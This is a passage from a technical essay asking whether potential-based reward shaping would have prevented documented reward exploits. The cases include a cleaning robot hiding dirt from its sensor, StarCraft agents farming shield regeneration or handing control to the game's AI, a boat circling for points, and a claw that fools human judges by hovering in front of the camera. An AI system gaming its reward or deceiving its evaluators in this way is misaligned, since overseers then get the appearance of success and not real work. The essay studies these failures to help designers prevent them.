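Osei's setup also departs slightly from the theorem's conditions. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, even when training cuts the episode off after a fixed number of steps. Osei describes no such adjustment at step 40. But with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 40 steps away counts for about 0.13 of its full value, so a robot that ends four cells from its target would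 gain or lose only about 0.1 points from this error.

### Paying for changes in the sensor reading

The agent's proxy reward resembles a potential-based bonus because it consists of differences. Without discounting, the changes in the sensor reading over an episode add up to the final reading minus the starting one. A robot therefore cannot profit from tipping dirt out and picking it up again, because tipping it out costs the point it gained. (Osei's robot cannot tip dirt onto the floor, so the experiment does not test this protection.)

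But the sum still contains the final reading, and a floor with four rugs gets the maximum. With discounting, the reward for a step splits into two parts. If S is the reading before the step and S′ the reading after it, then

S′ − S = (γS′ − S) + (1 − γ)S′.

The first part has the form of a potential-based bonus with the sensor reading as its potential. Over 40 steps, it adds up to about 0.13 times the final reading, minus the starting reading. The second part adds 5% of the current reading at every step. The agent therefore gets more reward if the floor looks clean sooner and if it looks cleaner at the end, and covering the dirt achieves both.

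Other designers reward the final state on purpose. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) train language models on long computer tasks, such as repairing a damaged database. After each turn, a program compares the files in the model's workspace with a correct solution and gives a progress score between 0 and 1. The model receives a quarter of each change in the score, plus one point if it submits a workspace that passes the final check. Without discounting, the changes add up to the last score, because the first score is always zero. Hu and colleagues keep the last score in the reward and state that they are deliberately changing the objective.

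When the reward includes a quarter of the final score, an attempt that gets halfway receives more reward than one that achieves nothing, even if both fail. Whether this is safe depends on the score. Hu and colleagues accept a task into their training set only if 14 attempts to game its score all get zero. A score that gave full marks for hidden errors would have the same fault as Osei's sensor, and rewarding changes in that score would not fix it.

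### When honest and exploiting policies earn nearly the same

One objection is that a good potential might lead the agent to the honest policy first. The agent would then have little reason to leave it, since the honest policy scores 23.9 on the proxy and the exploit scores 24.0.

In Osei's world, however, the two policies earn different returns even though they end with the same reading, because the agent discounts its rewards and trips to the bin delay the next pickup. Suppose the bin is in the centre of the grid, each unit of dirt is three moves from it, the robot starts two moves from the first unit, and each later unit is two moves from the previous one. A robot that covers the dirt raises the reading on steps 3, 6, 9 and 12. One that delivers each unit before fetching the next raises it on steps 3, 11, 19 and 27. Both reach a final reading of 24 before step 40, but with γ = 0.95 their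 returns are 2.91 and 2.16, and potential-based shaping leaves this gap of 0.75 unchanged.

Osei's potential also favours covering at first. In the same layout, a robot standing on the first unit has a potential of zero. If it covers the dirt, its next target is two cells away, so the bonus is 0.2 × 0.95 × (−2) = −0.38. If it picks the dirt up, it needs three moves to reach the bin and three more to reach the next unit, so the bonus is −1.14. The sensor reading rises by one in both cases, so covering immediately earns 0.62 points, while picking up loses 0.14. The robot that picks up recovers the difference on its way to the bin, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. A detour through the bin is never shorter than the direct route to the next dirt, so this potential's immediate bonus can never favour picking up.

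The objection has more force when the returns are close. Without discounting, covering all four units and delivering all four both earn 4 points, so both policies are optimal and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on what the agent happens to try, how it breaks ties and what its first estimates are. A potential can influence all of these. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for table-based agents, adding a potential is equivalent to choosing different starting estimates. If the potential leads such an agent to deliver dirt early, it may well keep doing so.

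The gap can also be small but nonzero. Suppose covering earns 4.00 and delivering earns 3.99. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.1 cannot reliably tell the two apart, and a potential might keep it on the honest policy of delivering until training stops. With more training or a better algorithm, the agent may detect the 0.01 difference and switch to covering, so honest behaviour that depends on poor estimates is least secure in the most capable agents.

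The theorem covers none of these effects. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls it "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". The theorem identifies the policies that are best once learning is complete.

In an experiment by Müller and Kudenko, how well shaping worked depended on the agent's starting value estimates. The agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and the potential was always the true optimal values. When all the estimates started at 0.01, the agent learned the route quickly and kept to it. When they started at 0, it also learned fast but took much longer to become reliable. When they started at −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

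Müller and Kudenko also note that if a task gives the same reward for ending an episode at the goal as for ending it elsewhere, potential-based shaping cannot create a preference for the goal. By the same reasoning, it cannot create a preference for the bin. When policies tie, a designer can look for a potential that happens to lead to the intended one, but would have to check by watching the trained agent.

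### A penalty that repairs the proxy

Osei then added a penalty of 2 points for each unit covered, and another 2 points if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end of the episode. Covering a unit raises the sensor reading by one, so it now loses 1 point overall. After training with these penalties, the agent's final run again ended with a sensor reading of 23, but the agent delivered two of the four units and covered none.

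The penalty fits the flaw in the sensor exactly. Let the proxy total be the rise in the sensor reading over an episode, the true total the number of deliveries, and the cost the number of units that the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. Each unit of dirt contributes as follows:

| | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still carried at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
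| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost, so for any policy and any episode,

proxy total = true total + cost.

This identity gives a bound. If the designer can make sure that the cost never exceeds some number K, for example by ending the episode when it reaches K, then

true total ≥ proxy total − K.

With K = 1, a robot that raises the sensor reading by 3 must have delivered at least two units. The bound holds in every episode, whereas a penalty only discourages the behaviour. But the bound does not make the robot deliver anything, since a robot that does nothing satisfies it with a proxy total of zero. Osei trained only with the fixed penalty and left the hard limit for later work.

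The identity also explains why the penalty works where a potential could not. Subtracting the cost from the proxy leaves the number of deliveries, so a penalty of 1 point per unit would have been enough to make the agent's undiscounted total, apart from the shaping bonus, equal to the true reward. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward during training. But the designer had to know both ways of cheating and be able to detect them, so the penalty supplies information the sensor lacks. The identity depends on features of this small world, where each unit of dirt has only one possible fate and the robot carries one at a time.

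Suppose the designer had instead put the penalty for covering dirt into the potential, by setting Φ to −2 times the number of covered cells. Without discounting, the robot would lose 2 points each time it covered some dirt, then get them all back at the end of the episode, when the potential returned to zero. With discounting, the points returned at the end would be worth less, but small positive rewards along the way would make up the difference, and the total would again be zero. Covering the dirt would therefore earn as much reward as before.

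Osei describes the repaired agent's policy as free of abandoned dirt, but its run has a proxy total of 3, a true total of 2 and a cost of 1. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have been carrying a unit at the end. For the first agent, Osei reports a proxy total of 2 but a rise from 20 to 23, which is 3, so one of the figures must be wrong. Neither discrepancy affects the identity, which follows from counting the dirt and does not depend on either run.

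The robot may still be holding a unit of dirt at the end because the network's input does not include the time. The input consists of the contents of the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, so the agent cannot tell when step 40 is coming and when it should stop picking things up.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because Osei also made other changes. The repaired agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. It also learned from 20 episodes of demonstrations by an honest policy, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. This suggests that the agent relied heavily on the demonstrations to learn to reach the bin, which takes a long sequence of actions that an agent rarely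 finds by chance. Without the penalty, covering would still earn more proxy reward, so an agent with demonstrations alone should return to covering if it trains for long enough. Osei did not test the penalty or the demonstrations alone, and tested the repaired agent only on the layout it had trained on.

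## Which documented exploits would a potential have prevented?

A potential would have prevented an exploit if the agent was exploiting an added bonus and the task reward itself favoured the right behaviour. Three questions help sort the documented cases: whether there was a task reward separate from the bonus, whether the agent earned reward by repeating a behaviour, and what the exploit would have earned if a potential had replaced the bonus.

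The answers below come from reasoning with the theorem, not from experiments that retrained the agents with a potential, and the round numbers are illustrative. Deleting a bonus also removes every exploit of it, but replacing the bonus with a potential leaves the agent some guidance.

### Letting enemy shields recover

The clearest case comes from a benchmark in which a team of learning agents fights small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) defines the goal as winning as many battles as possible. Researchers can train agents directly on that goal, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but by default the benchmark uses a shaped reward for damage, kills and victory. The task reward and the bonus are therefore separate, and both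 are documented.

Units of the game's Protoss race have shields on top of their health. An attacker must shoot the shields down before it can hurt the unit itself, and the shields come back if the attacks stop. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to exploit this. They could have finished off the Protoss units, but they repeatedly let the shields recover and then damaged them again. The agents had to pause their attacks to do this, because shields recharge only after 10 seconds out of combat, according to *JaxMARL* (2023), which describes a faster reimplementation of such battles.

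*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists rewards of one point for each point of damage, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning. Suppose that one enemy is left, with 100 points of health and 50 of shields. If agents earn points for damage and lose none when the enemy recovers, each cycle of depleting the shields and letting them recharge earns 50 points, so four cycles earn as much as the victory bonus. The agents can also run a few cycles and still collect that bonus if they win before the time limit. As with the three-state loop, the discount factor determines whether another cycle is worth the delay.

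The benchmark's code may have increased the reward from the exploit. *UneVEn* (2020), which trains teams on the same battles, explains that the default reward is the absolute value of the enemy's losses plus any kill bonus. The developers used the absolute value to keep rewards positive. But when the enemy's shields recharge, its loss is negative, and the absolute value turns that into a reward for the agents. They earn 50 points for shooting the shields down and another 50 as the shields recharge.

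Now let the potential be minus the enemies' total health and shields. It stands at −150 when the last enemy is intact and at −100 when its shields are down. Without discounting, one cycle earns:

| | Damage earns, recovery costs nothing | Absolute value | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields fall from 50 to 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shields recharge to 50 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| One cycle | 50 | 100 | 0 |

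With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would collect about 39 points of bonus over a 30-step cycle, but it would collect about the same by leaving the enemy alone for 30 steps.

The potential must also return to zero at the end of the battle. It is already zero after a victory, because no enemies are left. After a defeat, the agents receive the enemies' remaining health and shields as a final bonus, so that the bonuses add up to the same total in every battle. If the designers leave this step out, damage becomes a second objective. Suppose that a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and destroying the whole enemy army earns a bonus of 1. One tactic wins 50% of its battles and does no damage in the rest. Another wins only 45% but destroys 80% of the enemy's strength whenever it loses. Without the bonus, the first tactic averages 0 and the second −0.1. With it, they average 0.5 and 0.79, so training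 would favour the tactic that wins less often.

*UneVEn* comes closest to testing this. It compares the benchmark's default reward with an optional setting that drops the absolute value, so that agents lose points when enemies recover. Without discounting, the enemy health and shield part of this reward is exactly the potential-based bonus above. With two standard training methods, the change made little difference on most maps but improved performance on some. *UneVEn* hypothesizes that the absolute value had hurt learning because agents could earn points by letting enemies recover. A small effect is plausible, since only 8 of the benchmark's original 22 battles have Protoss enemies. But the comparison measured how often agents won and did not count shield cycles.

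Researchers can also notice this exploit from the returns alone. *SMAClite* (2023), a paper on another lightweight version of the benchmark, explains that the original divides each reward by the total available and multiplies it by 20, so a battle should return at most 20. The actual return can be higher because health and shields regenerate. A return above 20 is a reason to watch the recording, although shields may also recharge during an ordinary lull.

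A designer could also change the environment. The *JaxMARL* version has no shields and gives Protoss units extra health to compensate. Its developers say they left shields out because shields are unlikely to recharge in such short battles, but this also removes the exploit under any reward.

A potential would not have solved every problem with the damage bonus. In one battle, six friendly units face 24 enemies and should first move to a narrow passage where the enemies cannot surround them. Samvelyan and colleagues found that all the methods they tested got stuck on just damaging enemies for reward. With a potential based on enemy health, the best policy would be the right one, but agents could get stuck in the same way before finding it, because they would get the same immediate reward for damage and none for moving to the passage.

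### Touching the ball without scoring

Parr describes a robot soccer player that earns a reward for goals and a bonus for getting the ball. The agent "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. Here too the bonus is separate from the task reward, and the agent gains by collecting it over and over. If a touch is worth 1 point and a goal 10, an agent that touches the ball on every second step earns as much in 20 steps as it would from a goal.

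A simple replacement is a potential of 1 while the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. Each touch then earns 1 point and each separation loses 1, so vibrating earns nothing, and the 10 points for a goal determine which policy is best.

With this potential, a player also loses a point when it shoots. The loss does not change the best policy, but a player that has not yet scored might learn to avoid shooting. A potential that rises as the ball gets closer to the opponents' goal would reward a good shot immediately.

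In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller show another way to use such bonuses. They bred a team of programs for the 1998 RoboCup, a simulated soccer competition, by repeatedly selecting and recombining the programs with the best scores. Goals were too rare at first to guide the selection, so they also gave players up to a thousandth of a point for approaching the ball, up to a hundredth for kicking it and up to a tenth for keeping it in the opponents' half. A goal counted for a full point and a win for 20 points more than a draw.

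These bonuses are not potential-based, and a team that kicks more often can keep a slightly better score. But the limits also restrict how much harm the bonuses can do. Suppose that the total bonus B of any policy lies between 0 and b. Let h be the best policy under the task score J, and x the best policy once the bonus is included. Then

J(x) + B(x) ≥ J(h) + B(h), and so J(x) ≥ J(h) − b.

The three limits add up to 0.111, so a team that chases these bonuses could give up at most about a ninth of a goal per game. Andre and Teller write that the smaller scores have no appreciable effect once a team has learned to score goals.

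A potential gives a stronger guarantee, since it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the designer must express the hint as a number for each state. A limit works with any bonus, provided the designer caps the total for the whole game and not just the amount for each touch.

### Turning over a Lego brick

An agent can also exploit a bonus without going in circles. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The task reward was 1 in every state where the bricks were stacked and 0 in all others. Agents trained with this reward alone never learned the task.

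The researchers therefore added rewards for intermediate stages. The arm received 0.125 when its fingers were around the first brick and 0.25 when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which was supposed to be possible only if the arm was holding it. But the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, so the arm could collect the reward for a grasp by turning the brick over. That reward was a fixed amount above the threshold, so the arm gained nothing by lifting the flipped brick higher. Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward as one for the height of the brick's bottom face, which could suggest that a higher brick earned more.

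Suppose the arm flips the brick by step 30 and then leaves it alone. No movement repeats, but the arm earns 0.25 on each of the remaining 120 steps, for a total of 30 points. An arm that lifts the brick at step 50 and has it stacked by step 100 earns 12.5 points for holding it and 50 for the stack, for a total of 62.5. With these numbers, flipping is not the best policy even under the faulty reward, but it is much easier to discover.

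Turning the 0.25 bonus into a potential would remove the reward for waiting. Without discounting, the arm would gain 0.25 when it flipped the brick, get nothing while the brick lay there, and lose 0.25 when the episode ended. The total would be 0 for flipping and 50 for stacking, as under the task reward. Turning a one-time bonus into a potential would give the same totals, so a potential also works against exploits without a loop.

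However, the potential would still contain the measuring error. The arm would still get an immediate reward of 0.25 for flipping the brick and would have to learn from later experience that the gain does not last. To remove this misleading reward, the researchers would have to measure the height at the right point.

Popov and colleagues report a second failure that a potential addresses more directly. Some agents held on to the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose that 20 steps remain. Holding the brick earns 20 × 0.25 = 5 points. An attempt to stack it takes 4 steps without any reward and then, if it works, earns 1 point on each of the last 16. An agent that succeeds one time in five expects 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points from trying, so holding is better. Trying is worthwhile only if the agent's success rate is above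 31%, and the agent cannot improve that rate without trying.

With a potential, the arm earns nothing more by continuing to hold the brick. It loses 0.25 when it puts the brick down, but it would lose the same amount at the end of the episode anyway. The attempt is worth 3.2 points more than holding on, and any chance of success justifies it.

It is less certain that a potential would have taught the arm to stack. With rewards for reaching and grasping, the agents learned to grasp but not to stack. They solved the full task only when the researchers added rewards that grew smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second. This combined reward, which ranges from 0 to 0.5 before stacking, would be a natural choice for a potential.

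### When the game score is the reward

It is harder to say whether a potential would have prevented the exploit in CoastRunners, probably the most famous reward exploit. In this video game, players race boats around a course and score points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that an agent turned in a large circle in a lagoon and knocked over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

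The agent clearly earned reward by repetition, but accounts differ on whether there was a task reward separate from the targets. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, and the targets were a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. OpenAI says the reward was the game score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing, and that the game did not directly reward progress around the course.

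In the description with a separate task reward, the agent earns, say, 100 points for finishing the race. A designer could replace the reward for targets with a potential equal to the share of the course completed. Circling in the lagoon returns the boat to where it was, so without discounting a circle earns nothing, while finishing earns 100. The potential could also count how many targets are currently down, so that they still guide the boat. Hitting the three targets would then earn 3 points, which the boat would lose when the targets returned, just as the StarCraft agents would lose what they had earned when shields recovered.

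Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different arrangement of targets. They conclude that designers have to examine the environment as well as the reward. If the designer had rewarded finishing and used a potential for guidance, they would not have had to search the course for places like the lagoon, because the theorem holds for any layout.

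Now suppose the score is the task reward. If an ordinary race scores 1,000 points and staying in the lagoon scores 1,200, the 200-point difference remains after shaping with any potential. The designer could try to convert the targets into a potential, but if they are the only source of points, every policy would then earn the same total, and the agent would have no reason to finish the race or do anything else.

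OpenAI's description fits the experiment better because it explains what the agent was trained on. Krakovna and colleagues' description fits the purpose of the game, whose designers presumably placed the targets to draw players along the route. A potential could therefore have been part of a repair only after someone added a reward for finishing the race. Adding that reward would have changed the task reward, and the potential would only have made the new task easier to learn.

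The same problem is harder in NetHack, where the player has to reach the bottom of a dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, a feat called Ascension. Dharna and colleagues explain that a program can easily detect Ascension, but it is so rare that rewarding it alone gives agents nothing to learn from. Researchers usually train agents on the game score, which rises when they kill monsters, collect gold or go deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed one monster after another.

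The score was the only task reward these agents were trained on. If camping earned more points than exploring the dungeon, it would still have earned more with any potential added.

Suppose instead that a designer makes Ascension the task reward and uses the score so far as a potential. Without discounting, an agent that camps until it has 5,000 points gains 5,000 points of bonus and loses them all when it dies, so camping earns nothing in total. But an agent that fights its way halfway down and dies there also ends up with nothing, as does every other agent that never ascends, so the new reward gives no reason to prefer any of them to the camper.

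A better potential could count the levels the agent has descended and, once it has the amulet, the levels it has climbed on the way back. This would at least guide beginners toward the goal, but it would not break the tie, because the bonus for every level still disappears at the end of the game. Agents keep the points they score, which is part of the reason the score works as a training signal and also why they can exploit it. If the designer wants an agent that cannot yet ascend to value getting halfway, the task reward has to include progress.

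### Winning without fighting and pretending to grasp

The StarCraft agents learned another exploit that no potential could have prevented. They ran out of the area in which the learning program controlled them, and the game handed the units back to its built-in program, which was fairly good at fighting. Their rewards rose as training progressed, and the researchers at first thought the agents were learning to fight.

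Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the repair of the shield exploit. But Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark and supplied the account, recalls it from "the first experiments", in which the agents trained without reward shaping. By his account, there was no bonus to exploit. The reward for winning was not wrong in itself either, because the team did win its battles.

With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, learning agents that won 60% of their battles by fighting for themselves would average 0.2. If they won 80% by leaving the area so that the built-in program took over, they would average 0.6. A potential of −1 for every unit outside the area would penalize a unit when it left, but an equal bonus at the end would cancel the penalty, and leaving would still be better by 0.4. A lasting penalty for leaving could have worked. The researchers instead changed the environment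 so that the built-in program no longer took over at the boundary.

Samvelyan and colleagues had to fix a similar problem inside the area. In the ordinary game, an idle unit automatically fires back when attacked. They switched this off for the agents' units so that the agents would have to work out their own tactics.

In the final case, the fault was in the measurement. Researchers trained a simulated claw to grasp an object. A person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, but saw the scene from only one angle. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

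The human judgements were the source of the reward in this experiment, so there was no separate task reward. The exploit also did not depend on repetition. A potential based on the distance between the claw and the object would add the same total to hovering and to grasping, and hovering would look as convincing as before to the people judging it.

If a real grasp and a fake one look the same on the screen, they earn the same return, as covering and delivering dirt did for the cleaning robot without discounting. A potential based on the true position of the fingers might then lead the agent to the real grasp first. But a designer who can read the true positions from the simulator could use them to reward the grasp directly. The researchers improved the measurement by adding visual cues that helped the human judges estimate depth.

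### The cases compared

In this table, a potential counts as removing an exploit if the bonus no longer makes the exploit earn more than the honest behaviour. CoastRunners and NetHack appear twice because the answer depends on the choice of task reward. The bicycle and cleaning robot examples come from earlier sections.

| Case | Place of the exploit | Cyclic? | Removable by a potential? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
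| Bicycle circles its starting point | Bonus for progress | Yes | Yes | Riding away costs what riding closer earned |
| StarCraft agents let shields recover | Bonus for damage | Yes | Yes | Recovery cancels the reward for damage |
| Soccer player keeps touching the ball | Bonus for touching | Yes | Yes | Each separation cancels a touch |
| Robot arm flips the Lego brick | Bonus for lifting, with a measuring error | No | Yes, but the false hint remains | The bonus is gone by the end of the episode |
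| Robot arm holds the brick and never stacks it | Bonus for lifting | No, but the bonus arrives at every step | Yes | Holding the brick earns nothing more |
| CoastRunners, if finishing is the task reward | Bonus for targets | Yes | Yes | A circle leaves the potential unchanged |
| CoastRunners, with the score as task reward | Task reward | Yes | No | The lagoon keeps its lead in points |
| NetHack, if Ascension is the task reward | Bonus for score | Yes | Yes, but nearly all policies then tie | The points disappear at the end of the game |
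| NetHack, with the score as task reward | Task reward | Yes | No | Camping keeps any lead it has in points |
| Cleaning robot covers the dirt | Task reward | No | No | The sensor counts covered dirt as clean |
| StarCraft agents leave the controlled area | Environment | No | No | The built-in program wins the battles for them |
| Claw appears to grasp the object | Measurement | No | No | The human judges still see a grasp |

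## How can a bonus in potential form still mislead an agent?

The "yes" answers in the table assume that the designer implemented the potential correctly and that the agent trains long enough to find the best policy. If the designer mishandles the potential at the end of an episode or uses the wrong discount factor, the theorem no longer applies and the best policy may change. Even when implemented correctly, a badly chosen potential can stop an agent from learning the best policy.

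### Potentials at the end of an episode

Suppose an agent can leave a building by two exits, one worth 10 points and the other 8, with no discounting. The designer gives the worse exit a potential of 5, and the start and the better exit a potential of 0. The bonuses along any route add up to the last potential minus the first, so the total reward is 10 + 0 = 10 for the better exit and 8 + 5 = 13 for the worse one. The agent therefore learns to take the worse exit, even though every bonus has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

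Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traced this failure to γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the last state after N steps, which remains in the sum of the bonuses. The agent can change the size of this term because its actions determine where the episode ends. In an endless task, later steps would subtract this potential, but an episode that ends has no later steps, so Grześ sets the potential of its last state to zero. The two exits then return 10 and 8 again.

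Discounting gives little protection. In Grześ's example, one exit is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent prefers the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Two simpler rules were too weak. Ng and colleagues allowed no bonus for actions taken in a goal state, but the goal's potential also enters the bonus for the step that reaches it. Grześ once proposed paying no bonus on that last step, but this moves the problem back one cell. If the cell in front of the worse exit has a potential of 5, the agent collects 5 points on the way there and never returns them.

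Giving every exit the same potential is harmless without discounting, provided that every episode ends at an exit. With discounting, a shared potential of 5 adds 5γᴺ to the return of an episode that lasts N steps, so it rewards the agent for finishing early.

The same error can mislead a group of agents. Grześ considers a game in which two players can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10 to both. A large enough potential on the worst outcome makes that outcome an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

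Some designers break the rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode to speed up learning, but this gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. It changes the task, as it did for the parcel robot that kept its potential at the door, so the designer has to check that the new task still favours the right behaviour.

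### Episodes that run out of time

A time limit can end an episode in any state, and the bonus can mislead an agent that keeps the potential of that state. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to a goal, and training stops each episode after 20 steps, too soon for a robot to reach the goal. A robot that does a side job earns 4 points and ends up 8 cells from the goal. A robot that walks towards the goal earns nothing and ends up 1 cell away. If both keep their final potentials, the bonus gives the second robot 7 more points than the first, so its total is 3 points higher.

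Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero here too, but only in episodes that time out in that state. This is correct when the task really ends at the time limit.

Often, however, the time limit only interrupts a task that could have continued. Many learning programs then add an estimate of what the agent would have earned afterwards, which is called bootstrapping. The last state should then keep its usual potential. With shaping, the estimated value of that state is V(s) − Φ(s), where V(s) is its value without shaping, and the −Φ(s) cancels the potential in the last bonus. If the program bootstraps but sets the potential to zero, the agent gets a false reward or penalty at every time-out.

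### Two different discount factors

The γ in the bonus must equal the discount factor of the learning algorithm. If the bonus contains another number g, it splits into two parts:

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′).

As with the cleaning robot's sensor reading, the second part is an ordinary reward that the agent receives at every step it spends in a state with high potential.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent starts in a state with a potential of 0. It can step to a goal worth 9 points, which ends the episode, or enter a waiting room and stay there forever. The room gives no reward but has a potential of 10. With the correct bonus, where g is also 0.99, the agent gains 9.9 points when it enters the room and then loses 0.1 at every step, so the discounted total is zero. With g = 1, it gains 10 points on entering and loses nothing afterward, so it earns more by waiting than by going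 to the goal.

### A bad potential is a wrong first guess

Even without these errors, a potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora showed that, for a table-based agent, it has the same effect as raising the initial estimates by Φ(s), provided that the learning rate is the same. The result covers Q-learning and related methods such as Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent takes next. It also holds if the agent chooses actions by the softmax rule, which makes actions with higher estimates more likely. Wiewiora therefore recommends that designers with a finite table of states set the initial estimates directly and leave the bonus out.

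Correcting a wrong initial estimate can take many tries. Suppose a side room has a false potential of 10, and each of its four actions ends the episode with no reward. In Wiewiora's unshaped version, all four estimates start at 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try lowers one estimate by a tenth, so it takes 22 tries to bring an estimate below 1. An agent that always picks the highest estimate must visit the room 88 times before all four fall below 1. Until then, the room looks better than an exit worth 1 elsewhere.

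An estimate that is too low can do more lasting damage than one that is too high, because the agent may rarely return to a place it underrates. It keeps visiting places it overrates and so discovers the mistake. Wiewiora notes that when initial estimates are below the true values, the number of steps needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the task. With high initial estimates and no randomness in the environment, the growth is only polynomial.

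### Sign and offset

A potential can also reward an agent for doing nothing. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −10, an agent that stands still gets a bonus of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points per step. With Φ = +10, it loses 0.1 points per step. If the agent stands still forever at Φ = −10, its discounted bonuses add up to 10 points, the same total that every other policy gets from that state. But without discounting, the bonuses add up to 30 points over 300 steps, and an algorithm that learns from single steps or short stretches may respond to them.

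Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state leaves the best policy unchanged but alters what the agent sees at each step. Müller and Kudenko worked out how to choose the constant by looking at the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀ and an ordinary step has a task reward of r, the first update raises an estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

With γ = 0.95, Q₀ = 1 and r = 0, the threshold is 0.05. A step towards the goal with a bonus of 0.03 falls short of it, so the agent lowers its estimate for a good move. Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which raises the bonus for every ordinary step by b, and they set

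b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

Here b is 0.05, and the potential is 1 lower everywhere except at the end. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as starting the agent's estimates at 0 instead of 1.

The formula was tested in a grid world with γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if b had the value from the formula. In a version that deducted 1 point per step, again only that value worked, but the agent learned quickly in some runs and not at all in others.

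The failed runs show how shifting the potential can mislead an agent. With a penalty of 1 point per step and initial estimates of 0, the formula gives b = 1, which lowers the potential by 20. Ending an episode then earns 20 points more than before, wherever the agent is, even if the episode ends because time ran out. Some agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out.

With neural networks, the initial estimates vary and change during training, so Müller and Kudenko tried a range of values for b. In Cart Pole, where an agent earns 1 point for every step it keeps a pole upright, values of zero or less made learning faster, while positive values left performance close to zero. The likely reason is that a positive b rewards the agent for letting the pole fall. At γ = 0.99, for example, b = 1 adds 100 points to the last step. In Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 point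 per step until the car gets up a hill, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best. This fits the formula, since r is −1.

### Scale and small improvements

Scaling up a potential cannot replace shifting it. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 point and the cell next to it has a potential of 5. The final potential is zero, so the agent's first success brings 1 − 5 = −4 points and makes the goal look like a place to avoid. Müller and Kudenko show that with rewards of 0 and 1 and initial estimates of 0, the potential must stay between 0 and 1 for the first updates at both good and bad endings to have the right sign.

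Potentials that vary continuously cause another problem, because discounting can outweigh a small improvement. A rise of δ earns a negative bonus whenever

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 10, a step must raise the potential by more than about 0.1 to earn a positive bonus. A step from 10 to 10.05 earns 0.99 × 10.05 − 10 ≈ −0.05, so the agent loses points for progress. With negative potentials, the agent can gain points for moving backward. For example, a step from −10 to −10.05 earns about 0.05.

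As a remedy, Müller and Kudenko use a potential that grows exponentially. If Φ runs from 0 to 1 and the designer replaces it with 32^Φ, then at γ = 0.95 any rise in Φ of more than about 0.015 earns a positive bonus, however high Φ already is. Smaller rises still earn a negative bonus, so this reduces the problem without removing it.

### Walking into lava

A potential of zero at the end can also make failure attractive. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a line of lava with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no task reward. The agents saw only a small square of cells around them and learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. If an episode reached its limit of 324 steps, Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual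 potential, which with γ = 0.99 can change a return by at most 4% of the largest potential.

Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance and the other the length of the shortest safe path. Since the potential after death is also 0, an agent halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 points for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. The total discounted bonus is the same whether an episode ends in the lava or at the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has not yet found the goal has only seen that stepping into the lava earns a large bonus.

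| | No shaping | Shortest path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths, agent sees 7 × 7 cells | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
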